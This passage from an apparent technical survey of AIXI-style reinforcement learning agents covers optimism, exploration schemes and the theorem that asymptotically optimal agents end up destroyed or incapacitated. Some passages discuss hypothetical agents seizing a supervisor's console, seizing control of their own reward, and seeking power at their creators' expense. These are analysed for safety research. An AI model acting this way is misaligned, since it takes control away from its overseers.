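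In general, no agent can avoid this proportional growth with the size of the class, but many classes have a structure that allows a smaller error bound. Sunehag and Hutter define a law as a rule that predicts some features of the next observation. Compatible laws that together predict every feature make up an environment. If an observation consists of 20 binary features that never change, there are 2²⁰ possible environments, slightly over a million, but only 40 laws, one for each value of each feature. An observation that contradicts one law eliminates half of the environments. This reduces the bound from about 483 million errors to about 9,200.

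Random outcomes weaken the result. They may make a false hypothesis unlikely without ever ruling it out, so the agent drops an environment once the probability it gave to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability that any environment gave. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of 1 is 0.9 under a favourable hypothesis and 0.3 under a less favourable one. With z = 0.001, the agent drops the favourable hypothesis after four zeros in a row. An unlucky streak can eliminate the true environment, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − z(|M| − 1), which is 99 per cent for eleven environments. The guarantee also becomes asymptotic, meaning that the agent eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum, but the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Sunehag and Hutter prove an error bound for a variant that considers only the next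 reward, and conjecture that it extends to agents that look further ahead.

The value of the optimistic agent with several priors converges to the optimum, not just on average, if two conditions hold. First, each prior must dominate the truth, meaning that it gives every event at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. Every universal prior does this. Second, at every step from some point on, the optimal value under at least one prior must be at least the true optimal value. AIXI would have the same guarantee if its single prior met the second condition at all of these steps, whereas the optimistic agent can meet it with different priors at different steps.

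The result depends heavily on that second condition. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under geometric discounting, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. So for any finite set of universal priors, there are computable environments in which even the most optimistic prior is not optimistic enough.

The agent can't search an infinite class for its favourite environment, so it starts with a few environments and adds the next one on the list only when the number of disagreements among its current hypotheses has stayed below a budget. The budget grows without limit, so the agent eventually adds the true environment. If the budget after t steps is √t, for example, the agent allows fewer than 1,000 disagreements in its first million steps. For deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter show that the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the budget grows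 more slowly than time and the number of environments added is capped. Orseau had shown that AIXI lacks this property. The formal proof of Sunehag and Hutter's result covers agents that care only about the next reward. A smaller budget means fewer errors in the long run but a longer wait before the agent adds the true environment. When outcomes are random, a newly added environment can cause disagreement for an unlimited time, and Sunehag and Hutter leave the question of average performance open.

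*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) summarises the 2015 article as showing that maximising expected utility on its own can be strictly worse than optimism. This is true if the standard is asymptotic optimality, but not if it is expected reward under AIXI's own prior.

### The optimist at the lever

If the optimist has the priors p = 0.1 and p = 0.7, staying is worth 0.6 under both, while pulling is worth 0.1 under the first and 0.7 under the second. The highest value available is 0.7, so the optimist pulls at the first step. An AIXI that gave the two priors equal weight would have p = 0.4 and would stay.

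If the lever is bad, the agent's first reward of 0 rules out the good-lever hypothesis under both priors. In the button example, the agent lost one step to this kind of correction. Here it learns the truth by entering the trap, after which it has no decisions left in which to use that knowledge.

This loss adds only one error to the count. The good and the bad lever can be treated as a class of two deterministic environments, for which the bound allows about 460 errors. Just before the pull, the agent's policy is worth 0 and the best policy 0.6, which counts as one error. After the pull, no policy is worth more than 0, so the agent never makes another error, even though it has lost everything.

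This form of the optimistic agent is also more reckless than the form with priors, because it doesn't weight its hypotheses. It pulls the lever whenever its class contains a hypothesis in which the lever is good, even if the designer would give that hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance of being true.

Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent which can destroy itself can achieve optimality from then on by doing so. They conclude that a designer should demand rational action as well as a good error bound, though they accept that rational action will not prevent disaster, "since nothing can". But pulling the lever is permitted by their weaker axioms, which exclude a gamble only if it is unfavourable under every member of the set. Their reasons for weakening the axioms don't apply to the lever. The agent learns nothing from the pull that it can still use, and a short horizon isn't distorting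 its judgement, because the values are the same under any discounting.

As a precaution, they suggest that the agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment in its class, and then choose optimistically among the rest. At the lever, it would rule out pulling and keep its 0.6. If the lever was good, it would give up 0.4 per step, and the bounds would apply only to what the remaining actions can achieve. But the class must be small. In Hutter's pair of environments, where either action may be the fatal one, the filter excludes both. In the class of all computable environments it excludes everything, because every action leads to permanent punishment in some environment. A usable filter has to ignore far-fetched disasters, so somebody has to decide which ones are far-fetched. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*,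 went further and replaced the maximum over models with a minimum.

### Steering an optimist

Using several priors protects the designer against one bad one. Sunehag and Hutter suggest picking a handful of universal machines that seem natural, perhaps based on programming languages such as C and Haskell, which they say eases the problem of choice but doesn't fully resolve it. The agent with p = 0.04 would not pull the lever even when its designer lowered the reward for staying to 0.3. An optimist with the priors 0.04 and 0.5 does pull, because 0.5 exceeds 0.3, and adding a dogmatic prior to the set won't stop it as long as another prior favours pulling.

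Adding a prior that is more pessimistic about the lever doesn't change the optimist's choice, but adding a single optimistic one can make it pull. Larger sets of priors therefore make the agent bolder. If each machine had an independent 20 per cent chance of producing a p above 0.6, an AIXI built on one machine would pull the lever 20 per cent of the time, while an optimist with ten would pull it 89 per cent of the time.

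To keep the optimist away from the lever, the designer has to remove the hopeful prior, raise the reward for staying, or give the agent evidence against that prior. Without evidence, the reward has to exceed 0.7, or reach the maximum of 1 if the hypotheses carry no weights. Where evidence exists, a smaller reward is enough. If a warning label is nine times as likely on a bad lever as on a good one, reading it lowers the hopeful prior's probability that the lever is good from 0.7 to about 0.21, and the optimist stays. If the hypotheses carried no weights, the optimist would ignore the label unless it strictly contradicted the good lever.

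An optimistic agent can also act on a mistaken belief about what earns reward. Suppose a robot earns 0.8 per step for good work, as its supervisor intends, but one prior in its set gives a high probability to the hypothesis that the reward will be 1 forever if the robot takes over the supervisor's console. AIXI would try this only if its overall weight for the hypothesis were high enough, whereas the optimistic agent needs only one such prior. If the hypothesis is false, the robot finds out by seizing the console, which may be no easier to undo than pulling the lever. If it is true, seizing the console is the optimal policy, and the robot's error count is zero from then on.

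Such an agent may be hard to control even if it understands the reward correctly. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI's drive to maximise reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. An optimistic agent has the same goal and needs less evidence before it acts. To address the problem, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions that a user can specify. This would change the agent's goal, but if the agent still acted on the most favourable member of its set, it would keep testing its most optimistic hypotheses about how to achieve that goal.

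## Agents that never stop exploring

The optimistic agent tries an action only when some prior in its set predicts more reward from it. Other designs keep AIXI's Bayesian learning but add exploration that AIXI would reject because it expects to lose more reward than it would gain.

Several of these designs act partly at random, for good reason. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent, meaning one that always takes the same action after the same history, can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent has to explore for long stretches again and again, and the value of its policy drops each time. The proof does not cover randomising agents, which can let their probability of exploring fall towards zero and still explore infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*,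 give the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. It explores about 14 times in its first million steps and never stops exploring permanently, but the expected loss in value at any late step is tiny.

### Seeking knowledge instead of reward

The purest explorers ignore reward altogether. Laurent Orseau introduced the entropy-seeking agent in 2011 and, with Lattimore and Hutter, the information-seeking agent in 2013. Both plan ahead as AIXI does, up to some finite horizon, but they replace the reward with a score that they compute themselves. The entropy-seeking agent scores percepts by how improbable they were under its mixture, −log₂ ξ. The information-seeking agent scores them by how far they reduce the entropy of its weights,

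Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

which measures in bits how undecided the agent is between environments. Two environments with weights of 0.5 each give 1 bit, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.47 bits, and certainty gives 0.

In deterministic environments, the two agents have the same goal, because a percept can seem improbable only if the agent is uncertain about the environment. Their goals differ when the environment is noisy. For example, if an agent can toss a coin that it knows to be fair, each toss gives it 1 bit of surprise but teaches it nothing. The entropy-seeker may therefore keep tossing the coin, while the information-seeker explores elsewhere.

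Leike found a second flaw in entropy-seeking, which arises because the universal prior includes environments that may end. Suppose two environments have equal weight. After action α, the first returns the percept 0 with probability 0.1 and the second returns the percept 1 with probability 0.1. After action β, both return 0 with probability 0.5. If the environment returns no percept, the interaction ends. The agent can learn which environment it is in only by taking α, but it picks β because β's entropy score is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, while α's is 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20, or about 0.43.

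Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments. This optimality must be measured by the agents' own scores, since an agent that ignores reward has no reason to collect any. The agents are useful as components because they learn to predict the results of actions they do not take, whereas AIXI reliably learns to predict only the results of the policy it follows.

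### BayesExp: bursts of exploration

Lattimore's BayesExp alternates between AIXI and the information-seeking agent. It needs a threshold εₜ that falls towards zero over time, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the most information that any plan is expected to yield within the effective horizon (for a tolerance of εₜ).
2. If this exceeds εₜ, follow that plan for the whole effective horizon.
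3. Otherwise, take one action of the reward-maximising Bayesian policy.

An earlier agent from Lattimore and Hutter also explored in bursts, but it explored by random walk, and its guarantee covered only deterministic environments. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in environments with random outcomes too. Cohen and colleagues explained the argument in 2020. The agent's prior has finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain. Suppose the entropy is 100 bits. As long as the threshold stays at 0.01 or above, every burst has an expected gain of more than 0.01 bits, so under its prior the agent can expect at most 10,000 bursts. Bursts therefore become rare. Between bursts, the agent has roughly accurate beliefs about the results of every course of action, so its reward-seeking policy is close to the best one.

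The guarantee is only weak because the agent finishes each burst of exploration once it starts. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.01, a burst lasts 459 steps. If the burst brings no reward, the agent's value at the start of the burst is close to 0, however late it happens. BayesExp also needs an effective horizon that grows more slowly than time. Otherwise a single burst could take up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, and the average gap might never shrink.

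### Thompson sampling: acting on one hypothesis at a time

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a rule for choosing between options of unknown quality, such as slot machines. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to any countable class of environments:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
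2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights on everything observed, and draw again.

An optimistic agent always acts on its most favourable hypothesis, whereas a Thompson sampling agent acts on each hypothesis roughly in proportion to its weight. Thompson sampling needs no separate reward for information, because the agent will eventually act on any hypothesis that keeps some weight.

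Leike and colleagues prove, with no condition on the horizon, that this policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, so the expected gap shrinks to zero. The core of the proof can be seen in a case where a false hypothesis keeps a weight of 0.3 forever while the truth keeps 0.7. The agent then follows the best policy under each hypothesis infinitely often. If the false hypothesis were wrong about the results of either policy, evidence against it would accumulate and its weight would fall, so it must be right about both. It predicts that its own best policy earns at least as much as the truly best one, and because its predictions for both policies are correct, its best policy does earn at least that much.

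This version cannot achieve strong optimality. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that can collect a reward of 1/2 at every step at home or try a side path that, as far as the agent knows, may start giving reward at some unknown time. The path never does. A failed attempt at step t rules out only the hypotheses in which the path had started giving reward by then, so the agent tries again infinitely often. After the first step along the path, the best move is to turn back, but the agent is committed to its sampled environment and takes the second step too. Each time, its value falls short of the optimal value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, a bound that does not shrink with time and is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99 and 0.125 for γ = 0.5.

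Leike and colleagues left open whether the policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, and they point out that neither form of convergence implies the other in general. Later papers by Aslanides and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues (2019) list the policy as weakly asymptotically optimal, but this is less clear than they suggest.

They also prove that regret grows more slowly than time if the agent can recover from its mistakes. This means that if an agent behaves as badly as possible and then switches to the best policy, the loss from switching late must shrink as time passes. The condition is hard to meet under geometric discounting, because the horizon stays fixed and so recovery must keep getting faster. It is easier to meet with a discount of e^(−√t)/√t, which lengthens the horizon roughly with the square root of time. This gives the agent more time to recover, even though the horizon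 takes up a shrinking share of its life.

Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward while exploring. In one example, an agent faces 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.995, one unknown machine pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With γ = 0.99, a Bayesian agent settles for the first machine and loses 0.5 in total over 100 steps. Thompson sampling only chooses actions that are best under some single hypothesis, and every hypothesis ranks another machine above the first. It therefore searches for the best machine, trying about 50 on average and losing about 50 in reward.

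At the lever, the same habit is fatal. Let p be 0.1. Each draw has a 10 per cent chance of producing the environment with the good lever, whose best policy is to pull. The other draws tell the agent to stay, and since staying teaches it nothing, p is still 0.1 at the next draw. The probability that the agent has pulled after n draws is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is about 52 per cent after 7 draws, 90 per cent after 22 and 99 per cent after 44. It tends to 1. If p was well calibrated, nine in ten of these agents end up with nothing forever, although every one of them had 0.6 per step for as long as it cared to keep it.

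### Inq: exploring in proportion to what there is to learn

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, was the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Like BayesExp, it mixes reward-seeking with information-seeking, but it chooses between them anew at every step.

An expedition of length m is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step Inq considers expeditions of every length that start now, and also those it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago and might still continue. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

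ρ = min( 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain )

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability it takes the reward-maximising action. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1.

Inq completes an expedition only if it randomly chooses that expedition at every step. The chance of this is at most (1/36)³, or one in 46,656, for a three-step expedition, and about one in 76 billion for a five-step one. Cohen and colleagues concede that this seems inefficient, but the value of an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would plummet infinitely often, as BayesExp's can.

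In the proof, the exploration probabilities fall to zero because the total information is finite. Inq gives every informative expedition some chance, so as these probabilities approach zero, the information left to gain from any expedition also becomes small. The agent's predictions therefore become accurate for every course of action of any fixed length. Its reward-seeking policy is then nearly optimal, and the agent almost always follows it.

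One inequality in the proof bounds the expected number of steps at which the one-step expedition has a probability above 10 per cent. If the prior's entropy is 20 bits, the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1024 and η is 1, that number is at most about two million. Exploration could therefore be slow to decline, and the inequality does not limit what the agent does on those steps.

The theorem requires that the true environment is in the class, that the prior has finite entropy, and that the agent's horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. To make the entropy finite, Cohen and colleagues have the universal prior decrease slightly faster with description length. They tentatively suspect that no agent with an ever-growing horizon can be strongly optimal in this class, because the horizon may grow faster than the agent can learn about the future within it.

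### AIQI: random exploration without a model of the world

All these agents maintain explicit models of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning does not. Model-free methods learn directly how much reward each action tends to bring. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) as the first model-free agent with an asymptotic optimality guarantee in general environments. At every step, AIQI does the following:

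1. For each possible action, predict the return, meaning the discounted sum of the next H rewards, rounded down to one of M levels.
2. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest expected return. With probability τ, choose among all actions uniformly at random.
3. Update the predictors by Bayes' rule on the returns that have become known.

A return is known only after H steps. AIQI handles this delay with N separate predictors that take turns, so each has complete returns to learn from when its turn comes.

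The guarantee is strong asymptotic ε-optimality. For any margin ε chosen in advance, suitable settings make the gap eventually stay at or below ε with probability 1. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, Kim and Lee specify a random action at most once in 10,000 steps on average, at least 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of 917 steps and at least 1,307 predictors. The exploration rate stays constant, whereas Inq's fades, and the gap isn't guaranteed to close completely.

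AIQI needs random exploration to learn, and the proof depends on it too. Kim and Lee bound the prediction errors along a hypothetical sequence of actions by dividing by the probability that random exploration produces that sequence. At the settings above, with two actions, the longest sequences have 391 steps and a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶⁸². AIQI may improve one action at a time, much faster than this bound implies, but the theorem gives very little information about when it will improve.

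Another condition, called "grain of truth", is that the predictors must include the correct distribution of returns under AIQI's own behaviour, which itself depends on the predictors. A known way to resolve this circularity is the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Kim and Lee also use their method to repair the theory of Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The original proof for Self-AIXI relied on assumptions that other researchers considered unjustified, and adding a constant rate of random exploration makes those assumptions unnecessary.

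AIXI can learn to act optimally from a history that another agent generated whenever some policy can. AIQI lacks this useful property. It may fail because it judges each action by the reward that followed when the other agent was choosing the next actions. For example, if a cautious driver gets little reward on a fast road because he always leaves it at the first exit, AIQI may conclude that the road itself is bad.

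### How soon each agent pulls the lever, and what could stop it

The table gives the step by which each agent is at least 90 per cent likely to have pulled the lever. The assumptions are γ = 0.99, a threshold of 1/t for BayesExp, a new draw every 459 steps for Thompson sampling, η = 1 for Inq (counting only one-step expeditions) and one random action in 10,000 for AIQI. For BayesExp, the step given is the start of the burst in which the agent pulls the lever.

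| Agent | Cause of the pull | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | none | never | never |
| BayesExp | information above the threshold | 3 | 88 |
| Inq | one-step expedition | 4 | 201 |
| Thompson sampling | draw of the good lever | about 9,600 | about 1.06 million |
| AIQI | random action | about 46,000 | about 46,000 |

The agents that seek information are the quickest to pull the lever because pulling is the only informative action. At p = 0.1, pulling is worth 0.47 bits, and this value stays the same until they pull. Thompson sampling waits longer if it assigns the good lever a lower probability. AIQI's random actions do not depend on its beliefs, so it would also pull a lever that it knew to be fatal.

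A designer has few ways to prevent this. AIXI with p = 0.1 leaves the lever alone if the reward for staying is above 0.1. But raising that reward from 0.6 to 0.99 makes no difference to Thompson sampling, since a good lever still gives more, and BayesExp's bursts and Inq's expeditions ignore reward. Evidence against the lever only delays the pull. The warning label that held back the optimist lowers p from 0.1 to about 0.012, and Thompson sampling then takes 188 draws instead of 22 to reach a 90 per cent chance of pulling. It would be certain never to act on the good-lever hypothesis only if p were 0, and a universal prior does not allow that.

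Thompson sampling still explores more selectively than BayesExp and Inq. Suppose an agent can keep receiving a reward of 0.6, or pull a second lever that leads to a reward of either 0.5 or 0 forever. Pulling the second lever is worse under either hypothesis, so Thompson sampling doesn't pull it, while BayesExp and Inq eventually do to find out which reward it gives. Leike and colleagues describe Thompson sampling's exploration as more oriented towards reward for this reason.

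The same persistence corrects AIXI's dogmatic beliefs, which improves control where mistakes are reversible. The robot described earlier uploads its camera feed every hour because it believes its reward would otherwise stop. If it explores in any of these ways, it will eventually skip an upload, and the next reward will refute the belief without an operator's help. But the agent doesn't distinguish between skipping an upload and pulling a lever. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to test every trap, since any of them could hide something valuable. Cohen and colleagues later turned this remark into a theorem about destruction.

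### Grid-world experiments

Aslanides and colleagues (2017) compared approximate versions of these agents in small simulated mazes. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 10 × 10 grid. It can move in four directions or stand still, and it sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One unmarked tile, the dispenser, gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. The agents planned 6 steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures per decision and a discount factor of 0.99. The results are averages over 50 runs.

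The Bayesian agent, a stand-in for AIXI with equal prior weights, largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it settled for a poor one and never found the best, roughly as one would expect from the theory. When the agent's model included the maze layout and left only the dispenser's location uncertain, it stayed put after finding the dispenser, but it explored more with a model that treated every tile as a separate unknown. The conference paper reports that this second model brought more reward, while the earlier thesis by Aslanides reports that it brought less, so the effect on reward is uncertain.

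Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent despite its better guarantee. Each hypothesis it sampled sent it to a particular tile to wait, and if that tile was more than six steps away, its planner did not look far enough ahead to find a way there. It did not reach the dispenser before step 50 in any of 50 runs. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time (100 milliseconds per action) and planned 10 steps ahead, because planning with a single hypothesis takes less computation. Thompson sampling did outperform Q-learning (a standard model-free method) with random exploration.

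Among the knowledge-seeking agents, the entropy-seekers stopped exploring when they reached a tile that emitted random signals. In one illustrated run, the information-seeking agent ignored the dispenser when it came across it and had covered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. The entropy-seekers collected more reward than the Bayesian agent in one of the thesis's comparisons, and Aslanides had no good explanation for this. Part of the reason may be that the dispenser gives out reward at random, which gives an entropy-seeking agent a reason to stay there.

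Cohen and colleagues added Inq to the same software in 2019 and compared it with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. They kept the planning settings and the 50 runs, and used one dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On the 10 × 10 grid, the three agents performed about equally. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling acted at random whenever it sampled a dispenser location beyond its planning range, whereas Inq and BayesExp always had an incentive to visit new tiles.

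These results give some indication of how efficiently the agents search. They hardly test the theorems, which concern the distant future, and an agent that plans 6 steps ahead is a crude substitute for one with a horizon of several hundred. They also cannot measure irreversible harm, because the standard mazes contain none. The worst event is a bump that loses the agent 10 points, and the agent can always walk away. Average reward would be a poor measure of harm in any case, because if one run in 50 ended immediately in a pit with no reward, the average would fall by only 2 per cent.

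AIXIjs includes a demonstration in which a tile permanently alters the agent so that everything it perceives carries the maximum reward. The Bayesian agent searches normally until this tile comes within its six-step planning range, then heads straight for it. Afterwards it does nothing useful but still receives the maximum reward.

If one reachable tile in the maze, chosen at random, were an unmarked pit with no way out, an agent that would otherwise visit 90 per cent of the reachable tiles would fall in about nine times out of ten. The more of the maze an agent explores, the closer its chance of falling in gets to certainty.

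## Why guaranteed learning leads to destruction or incapacity

The ever-exploring agents explore for different reasons, but each eventually pulls the lever. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) showed that this follows from the guarantee itself. An agent that is certain to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including stochastic ones, ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided the true environment meets one condition. The 2021 journal version, by Cohen and colleagues, added incapacity to the title.

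In their earlier paper on Inq, Cohen and colleagues defended asymptotic optimality as the requirement that an agent make the best of whatever situation it is in. Researchers already knew that agents built for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, since it ignores whatever the agent has already lost, but the theorem shows that an agent meeting it still ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

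### The condition and the conclusion

This condition, called the No Heaven Assumption, requires that no course of action in the true environment lead to a value that approaches 1, the maximum. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that repeatedly gets a reward of 1 for 99 steps and then 0 on the hundredth never has a value above about 0.994, so its environment meets the condition.

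The conclusion concerns events, where an event is anything that can be true of the complete, infinite history, such as "the agent pulls the lever at some point". An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

- a situation that keeps recurring, and that a program can recognise from the history
- a computable plan with a fixed number of steps
- a probability ε above zero, such that carrying out the plan in that situation causes the event with at least this probability each time, independently of earlier attempts.

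If no such combination exists, the event "becomes inaccessible". The theorem states that if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The title follows from applying this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and Hutter call the agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible, presumably because an agent with any real power over its surroundings could use that power to destroy itself.

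The paper leaves the exact meaning of destruction open, because the theorem holds for every event. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that later observations and rewards no longer depend on what the agent does. For sceptics who doubt that a formal definition exists, the paper offers one based on the reader's brain. A history counts as destruction if, at some point in it, the reader would answer "yes" with a probability above 0.9 when asked whether the agent seems destroyed. The paper also notes that, under some theories of personal identity, an agent that arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine survives the loss of the original.

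### Why the agent has to try everything

An asymptotically optimal agent has to pull the lever even if the lever is bad. Suppose that an agent has some positive probability of never pulling a bad lever. As long as it doesn't pull, it sees exactly what it would see if the lever were good, so it might also never pull a good lever. Its gap would then stay at 0.4, and it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment, which the guarantee also covers. Warnings don't change this, because the class of all computable environments includes one in which the same warnings appear and the lever is good.

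Cohen and Hutter call the general version the Try Everything Lemma. According to the lemma, a strongly asymptotically optimal robot that keeps passing the same locked door will type 4, 7, 1 on the door's keypad infinitely often, along with every other code.

1. Pick a number n and construct an environment that copies the true one until the robot has typed the whole code n times. From then on, it gives the maximum reward forever. This "heaven" environment is computable because the true environment, the code and the test for standing at the door all are.
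2. Suppose the robot has typed the code n − 1 times, and after that it is infinitely often one keystroke short of the nth time but never makes that keystroke. Its history is then equally compatible with the true environment and the heaven environment.
3. At each of these moments, the best available value in the heaven environment is 1. The robot's own value stays below 1 by some fixed margin, because it collects only what the true environment gives, and the No Heaven Assumption keeps that away from 1. (A robot that acts partly at random may have some chance of making the keystroke soon, but along a history in which it never does, this chance fades to zero.) The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. So the robot can be one keystroke short of the nth time only finitely often.
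4. Now build up the code key by key. If the robot typed 4 at the door only finitely often, it would be one keystroke short of the next 4 at every later visit, which step 3 rules out. So it types 4 infinitely often. Each time, it is one keystroke short of typing 4, 7, so it does that infinitely often too, and the same reasoning adds the 1.
5. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, some plan causes it with probability at least ε at every attempt, and the robot carries out this plan infinitely often. The probability of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.01, about 37 per cent of robots survive 100 attempts, and about 0.004 per cent survive 1,000.

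Cohen and Hutter report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought this unlikely and never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, a possibility that an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to test by jumping.

A slightly milder version of the result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It applies only if the recurring situation takes up a positive share of all time steps in the long run. If an opportunity comes rarely enough, such an agent can refuse it every time, because the refusals hardly affect its average. This exception doesn't apply to the lever, which remains available at every step until the agent pulls it.

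Step 3 needs the No Heaven Assumption because an agent that already had nearly the maximum reward permanently would have nothing to gain from the last keystroke. Designers could grant an agent such rewards and build it to recognise this. It could then stop exploring, though Cohen and Hutter point out that this would basically freeze its policy. The same exception would cover an agent that had permanently seized control of its own reward. It makes no difference to Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which try everything whether or not they are in heaven.

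### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen. Suppose an agent pulls the lever with probability 1/t at each step t from the second onward. The probability that it has still not pulled the lever after step T is 1/T, which approaches zero, so the agent is certain to pull it eventually. Yet the average waiting time is infinite. A designer who plans to switch the agent off after a year therefore cannot use the theorem to calculate the risk during that year. The guarantee of good performance does not specify a time either, and slowing exploration to postpone the disaster usually postpones the learning as well.

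AIXI falls outside the theorem because it may stop exploring. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or steers into them.

The theorem does not apply to any program that can be written, since Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Practical agents consider smaller classes. Whether the proof applies to them depends on whether the smaller class still contains the heaven environments that the proof uses, one for every n. A finite class contains only finitely many of them, so an agent can reach a point where it has no reason to try again. For instance, the optimist with a finite class never pulls the lever if the lever is bad in every environment in the class, and it is still asymptotically optimal in all of those environments.

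If the agent can undo every mistake in the true environment, the theorem still holds but no longer implies any harm. Permanent loss of reward is then impossible from the start, so the event is inaccessible and the agent counts as incapacitated by definition, even if it is working perfectly.

### Destroyed, or out of danger

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, interprets the theorem to mean that either something eventually destroys the agent, or it becomes physically impossible for anything, including the agent itself, to destroy it. He considers the second outcome rather unlikely, so he expects the agent to be destroyed.

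In a world with lasting hazards this is a fair expectation, but "inaccessible" is a weaker condition than "physically impossible". Suppose the nth attempt at a risky plan destroys the agent with probability 1/(n + 1)², which is 1/4 for the first attempt and 1/9 for the second. Half of all such agents survive infinitely many attempts. Destruction remains possible at every attempt, but its probability eventually drops below any fixed ε, so it counts as inaccessible. The same could be true of an agent whose supervisors gradually made its surroundings safer. Under the theorem, this agent would count as "incapacitated", although it had lost nothing. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that destruction can become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that do not amount to true incapacity.

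The theorem therefore allows for a good outcome, but the agent cannot bring it about by being careful, because it will keep taking a recurring risk as long as that risk stays above some fixed level. The hazard must disappear, by chance or because someone removes it, before it causes the damage.

### Whether the lesson is to be Bayesian

Cohen and Hutter remark that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable given their result. One could object that if a Bayes-optimal agent, meaning one that maximises expected value under its prior, already behaves reasonably, then Bayes-optimality should replace asymptotic optimality. They instead end the paper by suggesting that the field needs more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents.

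Cohen answers that parenting and Bayes-optimality are compatible, since the simplest version of parenting has a Bayes-optimal agent at its centre. Such an agent still needs help, because how much it explores and learns depends on its prior. He accepts that it balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent does, though not necessarily correctly. If someone trustworthy can steer the agent towards situations where learning and safety conflict less, designers might as well use that help. In general, he thinks exploration is unsafe, so a person or some other trusted party should do it for the agent.

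The objection is partly right. The theorem is not evidence against Bayes-optimality, and a designer with a well-founded prior would have no reason to want the stronger guarantee, but such a prior is hard to obtain.

Another objection is that the guarantee covers absurd worlds. An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to prepare for the laws of physics changing tomorrow, whereas people know this will not happen and can act well without testing everything. Cohen replies that people are only fairly sure of it and, more importantly, that realistic uncertainty also forces them to either give up knowledge, and perhaps a better policy, or risk destruction. Deciding whether to take an untested drug is one such choice. Still, the certainty of destruction does come from requiring the agent to do well even in far-fetched worlds. A person who dismisses far-fetched hypotheses can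 stop testing them, but has no guarantee of doing well if they are true.

Shah, too, thinks that some exploration can be safe. An agent that has learned a good model, and has reasonable confidence in it, can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing permanently bad will happen. For example, he tries new foods when he is unsure whether he will like them but quite sure that they won't kill him. This describes most everyday exploration well, but it depends on already having a reliable model of what is poisonous, and people get much of that from other people. Shah agrees that under a stricter rule, which forbids the agent from ever causing a violation, the agent needs a mentor or parent who already satisfies the rule.

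### Three ways to give something up

A designer who wants the agent to survive can weaken the guarantee, restrict the environments, or bring in knowledge from outside.

Many existing methods weaken the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter list some that penalise risk, limit the variance of rewards, or maximise the worst plausible outcome. Agents that use these methods can refuse the lever forever, even if it is good. Nobody yet knows how much of the guarantee a designer must give up. Cohen and Hutter know of no formal guarantee for general environments that goes beyond matching some benchmark, such as a mentor's performance, without dooming the agent. They add that experiments will be "deeply aimless" until researchers know which formal results are possible.

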